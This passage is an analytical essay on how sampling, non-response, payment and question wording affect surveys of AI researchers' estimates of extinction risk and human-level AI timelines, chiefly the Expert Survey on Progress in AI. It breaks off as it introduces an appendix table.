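# Selection and incentive effects in surveys of AI researchers about risk and impact

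## The surveys, their questions and the ways an estimate can go wrong

Academics and research groups have surveyed AI researchers since at least 2009, asking them to estimate when machines will match human workers and how good or bad the consequences will be. Two of the estimates are widely quoted outside the field: the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and the year by which AI will be able to do everything people do for a living. Nobody can measure either quantity directly, so the published figures depend on who answered and why they answered as they did. A selection effect is an error caused by who ends up in the survey. An incentive effect is an error caused by what respondents or organisers stand to gain from one answer over another.

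### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first round had 352 respondents and led to a paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace posted in October 2025. The second round had 738 respondents, and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes it as a rerun of the first with almost identical questions.

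Both of those rounds went to authors who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and the number of respondents rose to 2,778. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote up the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2025, more than a year after the results first came out.

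For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published at the six venues in 2022, found email addresses for 92% of them, wrote to about 20,000 and offered $50 for taking part. About 15% of those it reached replied.

Each respondent then took a random path through the questionnaire. Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so the organisers could ask about many more topics than one person would sit through. They could also test wording, because when versions of a question are assigned at random, a large gap between the groups' answers must come from the difference between versions. One extinction question has only 655 answers from 2,778 respondents because the others got one of two sister versions. This has caused some confusion, since a reader may conclude that three quarters of respondents skipped the question. AI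 Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

AI Impacts has now published results from the 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expected dates moved earlier again. The 1,580 respondents had all published at top AI venues. AI Impacts calls the round the largest survey of AI researchers up to then, which seems to conflict with the 2,778 respondents in its own survey a year before. The organisers have mentioned tens of thousands of people who did not reply in 2024, which, taken literally, means fewer than one in ten answered. Researchers writing in 2026 still compare their results with the 2023 round. For example, in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models an ESPAI question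 and compared their answers with the researchers'.

### What the questions ask

The ESPAI has two terms for human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines, without any human help, can do every task to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, so they could be met even if law or habit kept people in their jobs. Both also exclude work for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The HLMI question adds the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents give dates decades apart for the two milestones, although the definitions look nearly the same.

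The extinction question is about the probability that future AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of its three versions, one is general, another narrows the cause to human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third adds a limit of 100 years.

Everyone also gets a broader question, which assumes that HLMI will exist at some point. Respondents divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of an extremely bad outcome. An answer of 5% for "extremely bad" is therefore the chance of such an outcome if HLMI arrives, and someone who doubts that it ever will could put the overall chance lower.

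None of these questions measures the risk of literal extinction alone. A respondent who imagines people alive but permanently powerless can give the same answer as one who imagines everyone dead. AI Impacts acknowledges this weakness in the survey and adds that respondents may have put only a small share of the probability on literal extinction, since some wrote in other risks. Newspapers that report "a 5% risk of extinction" leave out permanent disempowerment.

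### The 2023 answers

Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts give these figures for the four questions on catastrophe:

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
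| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Of these respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the date for a 50% chance had been 2060.

The median and the mean in the table are far apart because extreme answers affect the mean much more than the median. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19.6%. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 7.6% and the median would stay at 5%.

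Real answers are distributed in much the same way. Kauk reexamined the 1,321 replies to the general extinction question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Half the answers were 5% or lower. Because a probability cannot go below zero, only the high answers could be far from the median, and they pulled the mean up to three times the median.

Neither the median nor the mean is the correct figure. The median describes a typical researcher but doesn't reflect how worried the more worried half are. The mean does, but it can rise a lot if very alarmed researchers are even modestly overrepresented. The median can also stay the same while opinion changes. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both years, probably because a great many respondents answered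 exactly 5%. AI Impacts points out, in answer to a different objection, that the respondent at the 45th percentile also gave 5%.

The ESPAI median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but this is weaker evidence of a settled view than it looks. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences as the early ESPAI rounds and got a median of 2%, although they had reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI.

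The 2047 date is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reached 50%, not a median or mean of dates. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. Both steps involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and other reasonable choices could give a different year.

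### Where error can enter

With this many respondents, random sampling error is small. Kauk puts the standard deviation of the 1,321 answers, a measure of their spread, at 23 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of 1,321 gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the respondents were a random sample of the field, the mean of 16.2% would therefore lie within about 1.2 points of the field's own mean 95% of the time. The difficulty is the assumption of random sampling, because a bigger survey reduces random error but not an error that all the answers share. Such shared errors can enter in five places.

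Some errors come from who is invited. The sampling frame, the list of people from which the organisers draw those they invite, determines whose views can count. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey in which the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a lightly adapted version of the general extinction question. Before the event, their median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the ESPAI's researchers. Part of that gap may come from the altered wording, the use of bands, or the two years of AI progress between the surveys, but most people would guess that the main cause was who had chosen to come.

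The people who reply may also differ in opinion from those who do not, and the resulting error is called non-response bias. For example, organisers might invite 1,000 researchers, half of whom are worried about AI. If 20% of the worried half and 10% of the rest reply, the organisers receive 100 worried answers and 50 unworried ones, and an evenly split field looks two-thirds worried.

Respondents' incentives can also affect their answers. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to call the technology safe, and one whose grant funds work on AI catastrophes has a reason to call it dangerous. These incentives can influence researchers who answer sincerely, without their noticing.

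The wording of a question and the method of averaging can change a survey's estimate even when nobody's opinion has changed. In the table above, the people who happened to get the question about a catastrophe resulting from human inability to control AI gave a median of 10%, while those who got the general question about a catastrophe resulting from AI gave 5%. The narrower event cannot be more probable, because any catastrophe that results from human inability to control AI is also a catastrophe that results from AI.

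The format of a question matters as much as its wording. For UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team said the survey suggests that researchers are not concerned about an existential threat. That need not contradict the ESPAI, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation first. In the 2023 ESPAI, 86% of those who rated the spread of false information thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

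Finally, the experts may be unable to foresee the matter, however well the organisers choose and question them. An engineer in 1910 could know everything about engines and have little idea that cars would produce suburbs. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that when answers differ this much, only a few can be close to the truth. In partial defence, they note that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when the individual guesses are poor. That holds to the extent that the errors fall on both sides and cancel, but if most researchers err in the same direction, the average will too.

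How much these problems matter depends on whether a reader uses the number as a forecast or as a record of what researchers think. AI Impacts defends the survey mostly as a record of opinion. It argues that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and the answers show that many do, even if their percentages are rough. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation likewise values its answers as evidence of how researchers see the risks and does not claim that they have predictive power. Respondents' poor foresight does not make the number a worse record of opinion, but a skewed set of respondents or a leading question makes it less reliable for both uses.

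Foresight can be scored once a question has an outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. For example, a researcher might give an 80% chance that AI will write a working payment website by a certain year. If it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than answering 50% throughout.

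The formula also rewards honest answers. A researcher who believes the probability is 80% can expect an average score of 0.16 by reporting 80%, and a worse score of about 0.18 by exaggerating to 95%. ESPAI respondents have no such incentive on the extinction question, because nobody will score their answers in time for the scores to be useful.

One substitute is to check how well the same people, or other people, have forecast questions that have since resolved. Superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments of mostly short-term questions, put the risk of extinction from AI well below AI experts' estimates. But accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two may not carry over to questions about the rest of the century.

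## Who is invited to answer

There is no register of AI experts, so survey organisers have to draw up their own lists. They usually select people by publications, meeting attendance, job or prominence. Each of these criteria includes some people a reader might not call experts and leaves out others the reader would.

### Authors of papers

Researchers are eligible for the ESPAI if they wrote or co-wrote at least one paper at a chosen venue in the previous year. The 2022 round went to a random half of those eligible, because AI Impacts shared the collected addresses with another survey. The publication rule is easy to check and gives the organisers no say over individual names, which protects them from accusations of favouritism.

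The rule lets in many beginners, since students write many of the papers at these conferences. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. More senior respondents would have been slightly less worried. Among all respondents in 2023, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their current field. Citations made less difference, as the share was 56% among researchers with over 10,000 citations.

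ESPAI invites only people with a recent paper at one of the venues it samples, so it misses people at AI companies who do not publish, and they may know the most about current systems. For example, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking for tools to slow automated AI development, but only those with such a paper could have received an ESPAI invitation.

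Publication lists include researchers from many countries, and this affects the result. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction question, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. They also expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than everyone else. A survey limited to American-trained researchers would leave out the group that gave the higher extinction estimate. On the broader question about extremely bad outcomes, though, the median was 5% in every region.

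Inviting people from a list of authors also reproduces the field's imbalances. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), 91% of respondents were men, as were 89% of the people who did not reply. That is an accurate picture of the field for a survey of what AI researchers think, but it may matter more to someone who wants a forecast, because women in the 2023 ESPAI generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

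Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 people who published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. Most of the 524 who took part answered in September and October 2019, and some answered a corrected version in March 2020. The question about the long-run impact of HLMI received 373 answers. The median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 27% for a good one, 16% for a neutral one, 10% for a bad one and 2% for an extremely bad one.

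Organisers can also pick authors from a single branch of AI. In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the field that works on getting computers to handle language. According to Grace and colleagues, 327 people from a target population of 6,323 took part. Thirty-six per cent of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

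### Meetings, jobs and personal choice

Many early surveys polled the people at a conference because this is cheaper, but people go to a conference because its subject interests them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collected results from several such meetings.

In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference marking fifty years of the field, asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The audience included all the living participants of the 1956 meeting that gave the field its name, and some graduate students. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

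Three years later, Baum and colleagues handed out a questionnaire at AGI 2009, a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Their 21 respondents gave a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. The questions were different, but wording alone seems unlikely to explain the change from "never" to "within about 35 years". People who think general AI is impossible have little reason to attend a conference about building it.

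The effect may differ between such meetings. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed attendees at a conference in Oxford whose audience overlapped considerably with that of AGI 2009. The 35 respondents gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, which was somewhat more cautious than the answer at AGI 2009.

Inviting people by job avoids favoring those who are drawn to a particular meeting. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling firm, surveyed 216 computer science professors about where "we will land with AI in the end". Grace and colleagues report that 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% somewhat or extremely pessimistic. But a list of professors leaves out students and full-time company researchers, and many computer science professors do not work on AI.

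The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation instead sought a broad sample, with respondents from universities, companies and governments in more than 90 countries. Its researchers wanted to hear from people outside the usual debate. Tech Brew (2025) quotes them as writing that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out a wide range of views. One difficulty with a broad list is that the overall figure depends on the mix of respondents. Academics in that survey were more likely than the British public to say that AI companies should need explicit permission to train on someone's work, while people in the industry were more willing than the public to let companies use anything publicly available. A larger share of industry respondents would therefore shift the overall figure.

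Finally, organisers can hand-pick a panel or ask experts to nominate others. This is the best way to reach well-informed people who do not publish, and the LEAP panel depends on such choices. However, people tend to nominate those whose work they know and respect. If the first ten nominators all work on AI safety, the panel will probably contain many safety researchers, even if each nomination was fair.

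The table compares the main surveys. A dash means the number of people invited is unknown or the organisers had no fixed list.

| Survey | Year | Whom the organisers invited | Number invited | Number answering | Closest result on risk (or date) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 2009 | People at the AGI 2009 conference | – | 21 | 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Two conference audiences, a Greek AI association and 100 highly cited authors | 549 | 170 | "Extremely bad" outcome: mean 18% |
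| Zhang and colleagues | 2019–20 | Authors at NeurIPS or ICML | 2,652 | 524 | "Extremely bad" outcome: median 2% |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 6,323 (target population) | 327 | 36% call a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible |
| Generation Lab | 2023 | Computer science professors | – | 216 | 17% pessimistic |
| ESPAI (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 18,459 (working addresses) | 2,778 | "Extremely bad" outcome: median 5%, mean 9% |
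| UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation | 2025 | Researchers in over 90 countries | – | Over 4,000 | Open question about worries, no probability |

Comparing entries in the last column shows little about the effect of the invitation list, because nearly every row has a different question. Isolating that effect requires giving the same questionnaire to several groups.

### One questionnaire, four groups

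Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, an easier standard than the ESPAI's. They asked when it would arrive, how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years after that, and how good or bad the long-run result would be. For the last question, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, as in the ESPAI, and the worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

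The organisers invited four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. Its members mostly did no technical work and were often critical of claims about easy progress. The second had attended two conferences in Oxford in 2012 on artificial general intelligence and its impacts. The third consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for published researchers. The fourth consisted of the 100 most cited living authors in AI, taken from a Microsoft database. They were mostly senior, and many were American.

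| Group | Invited | Answered | Even chance of HLMI (median year) | Far beyond humans within 30 years of HLMI (median) | "Extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| General intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

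The groups were only ten years apart on the date of HLMI, but the highest estimate of an extremely bad outcome was four times the lowest. Chance probably does not explain a gap that large. The actual difference was 18 points, whereas the difference between a group of 72 and a group of 26 would have a standard error of about 5 points if individual answers varied as much as Kauk found for the ESPAI's extinction question, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

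The audience at the conferences on general intelligence expected HLMI earliest, was the most confident of rapid progress afterwards and was the most afraid, which fits the idea that those conferences attracted believers. That idea does not fit the philosophers, who expected HLMI about as late as the technical researchers did and still gave 18% to an existential catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom describe the two conference audiences as "theoretical" and the other two groups as "technical", but they also write that the vast majority of people at the general intelligence conferences did technical work. A simpler possibility is that both audiences had chosen to spend several days on the large questions about AI, and people who do that take extreme outcomes more seriously. They may have been worried to begin with, or the arguments may have persuaded them, and we cannot tell which by comparing groups.

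The organisers' summary gives a chance of "about one in three" (31%) that the development turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity. This figure depends heavily on the mix of groups. The two conference audiences made up 36% of the people invited but 68% of those who answered. Without the conferences, the average for the Greek association and the most cited authors, weighted by number of respondents, is 20%. For an extremely bad outcome alone, the weighted average is 7% for these two groups and 22% for the conference audiences.

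The comparison is weakened because the groups differed in who replied as well as in who was invited. About 65% of the general intelligence audience answered, against 10% of the Greek association. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, was invited but refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided, so the results leave out a prominent sceptic. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents from the philosophy conference and the most-cited group, and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to settle much.

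### Adding four more venues

Inviting authors from more venues made little difference to most forecasts in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two venues to six, which could have made the new results impossible to compare with the old ones. Grace and colleagues therefore compared authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those from the added venues. For 35 of 38 milestones, the two groups' dates for a 50% chance were less than seven months apart. The gap was about three months for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The largest gap was six years, for full automation of labor, which is small given that respondents as a whole put that milestone 93 years away.

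These gaps may be somewhat too small. According to the article's main text, the comparison is between the NeurIPS and ICML authors and the full sample, of which they made up 58%. A group differs less from a total that includes it than from the rest of that total. Also, 529 people had published at both an old and a new venue. Even if the true gaps are two or three times as large, most would still be under two years.

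The milestone comparison covers only dates. Müller and Bostrom's four groups also gave fairly similar dates, but their estimates of catastrophe diverged. The ESPAI result is good evidence that the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 did not come from adding venues, but weaker evidence that the extinction figures would be similar with a different invitation list. All six venues also publish similar work by similar authors, so adding four of them is a far smaller change than going from a conference of philosophers to a list of highly cited engineers.

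### Which differences the invitation list can explain

Some of the disagreement between surveys disappears when the same statistic is compared for similar groups. Müller and Bostrom's overall figure of 18% for an extremely bad outcome is a mean, while the ESPAI's 5% is a median. The ESPAI's mean in 2023 was 9%. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the two groups chosen for professional standing gave means of 6% and 8%. Published researchers thus gave similar answers a decade apart, even though the surveys defined HLMI differently, and the older survey's overall mean was most likely higher because of who was invited.

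Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2%, while the ESPAI got 5%. This difference is hard to attribute to who was invited, because both surveys invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML. Timing doesn't explain it either, since the ESPAI median was the same before and after Zhang and colleagues' survey. The remaining explanations are the reworded questions or a difference in who replied.

Surveying professors instead of the ESPAI's population seems to have made little difference to the share of optimists, based on roughly similar questions. The Generation Lab found that 72% of professors were optimistic about where AI will end up, and in the ESPAI of the same year, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. A journalist who compared the professors' optimism with the ESPAI's extinction figures would see a conflict between two groups of experts, even though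 most ESPAI respondents were optimists too.

The computational linguists' answers are harder to compare with the ESPAI's. A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war need not cause extinction, so it is more likely than the event in the ESPAI's extinction question. "Plausible" also has no fixed meaning, and a researcher who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably agree or disagree. The 36% could therefore reflect either more worry or less than the ESPAI's respondents expressed.

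The same caution applies to the newest result. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents chose the rate of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose a slower rate, while 27% chose the current rate and 39% a faster one.

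Opinion may well have moved that far in three years, given how much AI has improved. But the 2023 question was about AI progress in general and had no option to stop. Someone could want AI in medicine to advance quickly and still want to hold back the most advanced models. An invitation list with more safety researchers could also produce a majority for slowing down without anyone changing their mind. Asking authors from the same six venues the 2023 question again would show how much of the difference is a change of opinion.

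## Who replies, and how far non-response can move the result

In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 researchers, and 2,778 of them responded. How well the published figures describe the field depends on how the other 15,681 would have answered.

Statisticians express the possible error in a short formula:

bias = share not replying × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

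For example, respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%. If the 85% who did not reply would have given a mean of 5%, the bias is 0.85 × (9 − 5) = 3.4 percentage points, and the mean for everyone invited would be 5.6%. If they would also have given 9%, there is no bias, despite the low response rate.

A low response rate therefore biases the result only when the decision to reply is correlated with opinion. In that case, the same gap in reply rates distorts the result more when fewer people reply overall. Suppose half of a field is worried about AI, and worried researchers are five percentage points more likely to reply. If 72.5% of the worried researchers and 67.5% of the others reply, the worried make up 52% of respondents, close to the true 50%. If only 17.5% and 12.5% reply, the worried make up 58%.

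### How much a response rate matters

*The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) pooled 59 studies in which non-respondents could be compared with respondents, for example through official records. The response rate by itself was a poor guide to the size of the bias, which often varied a lot between questions in the same survey. In large household surveys, repeated visits to the same addresses change the results by less than two percentage points on average, although those surveys get far higher response rates than the ESPAI.

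None of this shows that a particular survey is free of non-response bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that statisticians can generalise from a sample because the respondents are a random selection from the population, and that heavy non-response undermines this justification. Organisers then need other evidence that the people who replied resemble the people who didn't.

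Interest in the topic is one reason to expect people who reply to a survey to differ from those who don't. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (Groves, Presser and Dipko, 2004) describes an experiment based on leverage-salience theory, which holds that people weigh features of a survey such as its topic, length and payment differently, and that a feature affects their decision more when the invitation draws attention to it. The experimenters offered surveys on five topics to five populations, with two levels of payment. They expected people to cooperate more on topics that interested them, and expected money to weaken that tendency by giving uninterested people a reason to take part. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) cites this experiment and related work for the view that interest makes people more likely to reply.

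If the theory is right, a survey about AI risk should conceal its topic and pay people. AI Impacts did both, with some gaps.

### The 2023 result under different assumptions

In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. We can infer very little about the field from this figure without an assumption about the 85% of invitees who didn't respond. If none of them would have given 5% or more, the share among everyone invited would be 0.15 × 57.8% = 8.7%. If all of them would have, it would be 8.7% + 85% = 93.7%.

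Both extremes are absurd, so a more useful question is how much bias would change the headline result. The median is at least 5% as long as half of all researchers would give 5% or more. It falls below 5% if fewer than 48.6% of non-respondents would do so, since 0.15 × 57.8 + 0.85 × 48.6 ≈ 50. That threshold is only about nine percentage points below the 57.8% of respondents who gave 5% or more.

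The same threshold implies a difference in reply rates. If the field is evenly split and 57.8% of respondents are worried, worried researchers were 57.8 ÷ 42.2, or about 1.37, times as likely to reply as the others. With an overall response rate of 15%, 17.3% of the worried half replied, compared with 12.7% of the other half.

The table applies the same calculation to other ratios. Each row assumes that people who would give at least the stated probability replied at a higher or lower rate than everyone else.

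| Likelihood of replying, compared with everyone else | Share of all invited who would give at least 5% | Share who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 67% | 48% |
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% |
| 1.37 times as likely | 50% | 31% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 48% | 29% |
| Twice as likely | 41% | 23% |
| Three times as likely | 31% | 17% |

A modest difference in reply rates would lower the median of 5%, although perhaps not by much. The finding that a sizeable minority of researchers takes the risk seriously is much less sensitive to non-response. Even if researchers who would put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would still make up about one in six of those invited.

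Non-response could also have made the median too low. On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If people who would give less than 10% were only about 1.13 times as likely to reply as everyone else, correcting for that would raise the median from 5% to 10%.

### Invitations, payments and reminders

The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it wasn't completely neutral. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the emails linked to earlier ESPAI results and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so anyone who looked into these or remembered the press coverage could guess that the survey would ask about risk. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages do not give extinction much prominence. For instance, the abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about when AI will reach various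 milestones.

Before the main mailing, AI Impacts tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered about 1,000 people $50 or an equivalent charitable donation, and offered another group of about 1,000 nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 was generous for a student but perhaps not for a well-paid engineer.

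If money brings in people who do not care about the topic, the pilot could have shown whether those people are less worried by comparing the paid group's answers with the unpaid group's. But the unpaid group was later offered money too, so this comparison is limited to the first few days.

Most people received their invitation on 15 October and four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October. Reminders seem to matter a good deal. In 2022, response rates were 8% to 9% before the reminders and about 17% after. But the survey may have missed busy people simply because nine days is a short time for someone who is travelling or facing a deadline.

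Even when the invitation is vague, people can look at the questions and leave. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them, or 15%, left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third page mentioned human extinction. AI Impacts concludes that there was little room for bias at this stage.

Dropout could have had a larger effect than that. If all 492 had finished the survey and none had given an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, the share doing so would have dropped from 57.8% to about 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. People abandon online surveys for many ordinary reasons, so the real effect was surely smaller, but the calculation shows that this median is easy to move.

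Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that few researchers stayed away because of the risk questions, since people who object to such questions should also quit when they reach them. This is some evidence, though not strong, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and expects $50 has good reasons to finish it, whatever they think of the questions. Those reasons are weaker for someone deciding whether to open an email.

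The argument is also weaker for the previous round. In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished, and 559 of 738 answered the question about the long-run impact of HLMI. The share giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in that round to 38% in the next, but the missing answers complicate the comparison. If everyone who didn't answer in 2022 would have given less than 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36%, slightly below the later figure. That assumption is too extreme, but if unworried people were more likely than others to quit in 2022, part of the apparent fall in concern came from more people finishing the later survey.

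### How respondents compare with non-respondents

AI Impacts also directly compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, searching public sources for each person's gender, region, year of starting a PhD, citations, and whether they worked in industry or academia. It then checked whether groups under-represented among respondents had different opinions.

| Group | Presence among respondents | Answers, according to Grace and colleagues |
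|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 61% as common as among non-respondents | Median of 5% on extinction, the same as academics |
| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited | 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 57.8% overall |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited | Those with a first degree from Asia gave extinction a median of 10% and expected HLMI 11 years earlier |

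The first three differences in reply rates are larger than the 1.37-fold difference that would bring the median below 5%. They have little effect on the result because industry staff and highly cited authors give nearly the same answers as other researchers, and because women are only around one in ten of the people invited. If women are 10% of non-respondents and 6.6% of respondents, and the mean probability they give to an extremely bad outcome is five percentage points lower than men's, correcting for their lower reply rate would lower the overall mean by about 0.15 percentage points.

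Age and seniority might still matter a little. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance was 58.8% among those who had started a PhD by 2018 and 54.7% among those who had started by 2003. Both figures are above half, so adding more respondents like these senior ones would not by itself bring the median below 5%.

The sample has too few people in Asia, which probably makes the published extinction figures too low. AI Impacts makes this point in its own defence, and it is fair, because a representative sample would include more people from the region whose researchers gave higher estimates. The regional categories don't match exactly, because the comparison of answers uses where people took their first degree, while the search of public records may have classified some people by where they live now.

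Joshua Blake, commenting on the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested weighting the answers to correct for such differences. He expected this to widen the spread of the forecasts, because women were more uncertain and less likely to reply, but otherwise to have only small effects. The figures in the table support his expectation of small effects.

However, weighting assumes that a woman in industry who did not reply would have answered like one who did, and more demographic data would not remove the need for this kind of assumption. If, within each demographic group, people who find talk of extinction ridiculous are more likely to delete the email, the respondents could match the non-respondents on every characteristic in the table and still be more worried. The search of public records could not show what people thought about AI.

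### Researchers who had thought little about the subject

The best evidence that enthusiasts do not produce the 5% median is that few respondents reported a particular interest in the topic. The survey asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with five answers from "very little" to "a great deal". Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the questionnaire explained as having had a particular interest in the topic. For the timing of HLMI, 7.6% chose it.

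AI Impacts then looked only at people who had thought about the social impacts "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey because of strong feelings about it, so this restriction should exclude most of those who responded out of concern about AI.

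This is a good answer to one version of the criticism, that AI safety researchers flooded the survey. That claim is mistaken, or at least does not explain the median. AI Impacts thinks safety researchers probably were more likely to take part, and a few people wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited, but there are too few safety researchers to matter much.

The answer is less effective against another version of the objection, in which sceptics stay away, because removing enthusiasts from the sample does not add the missing sceptics. A researcher who briefly considered AI catastrophe and dismissed it as nonsense belongs in the group that had thought little, but may well have ignored the survey. A sceptic who has thought a lot about it and stays away is missing from the other group. Hubert Dreyfus, for example, had been thinking about the limits of AI for decades when he refused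 to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire.

There is also an error in the published evidence on this point. An appendix table in the paper by Grace and colleagues gives the following shares for the question about the long-run impact of HLMI:

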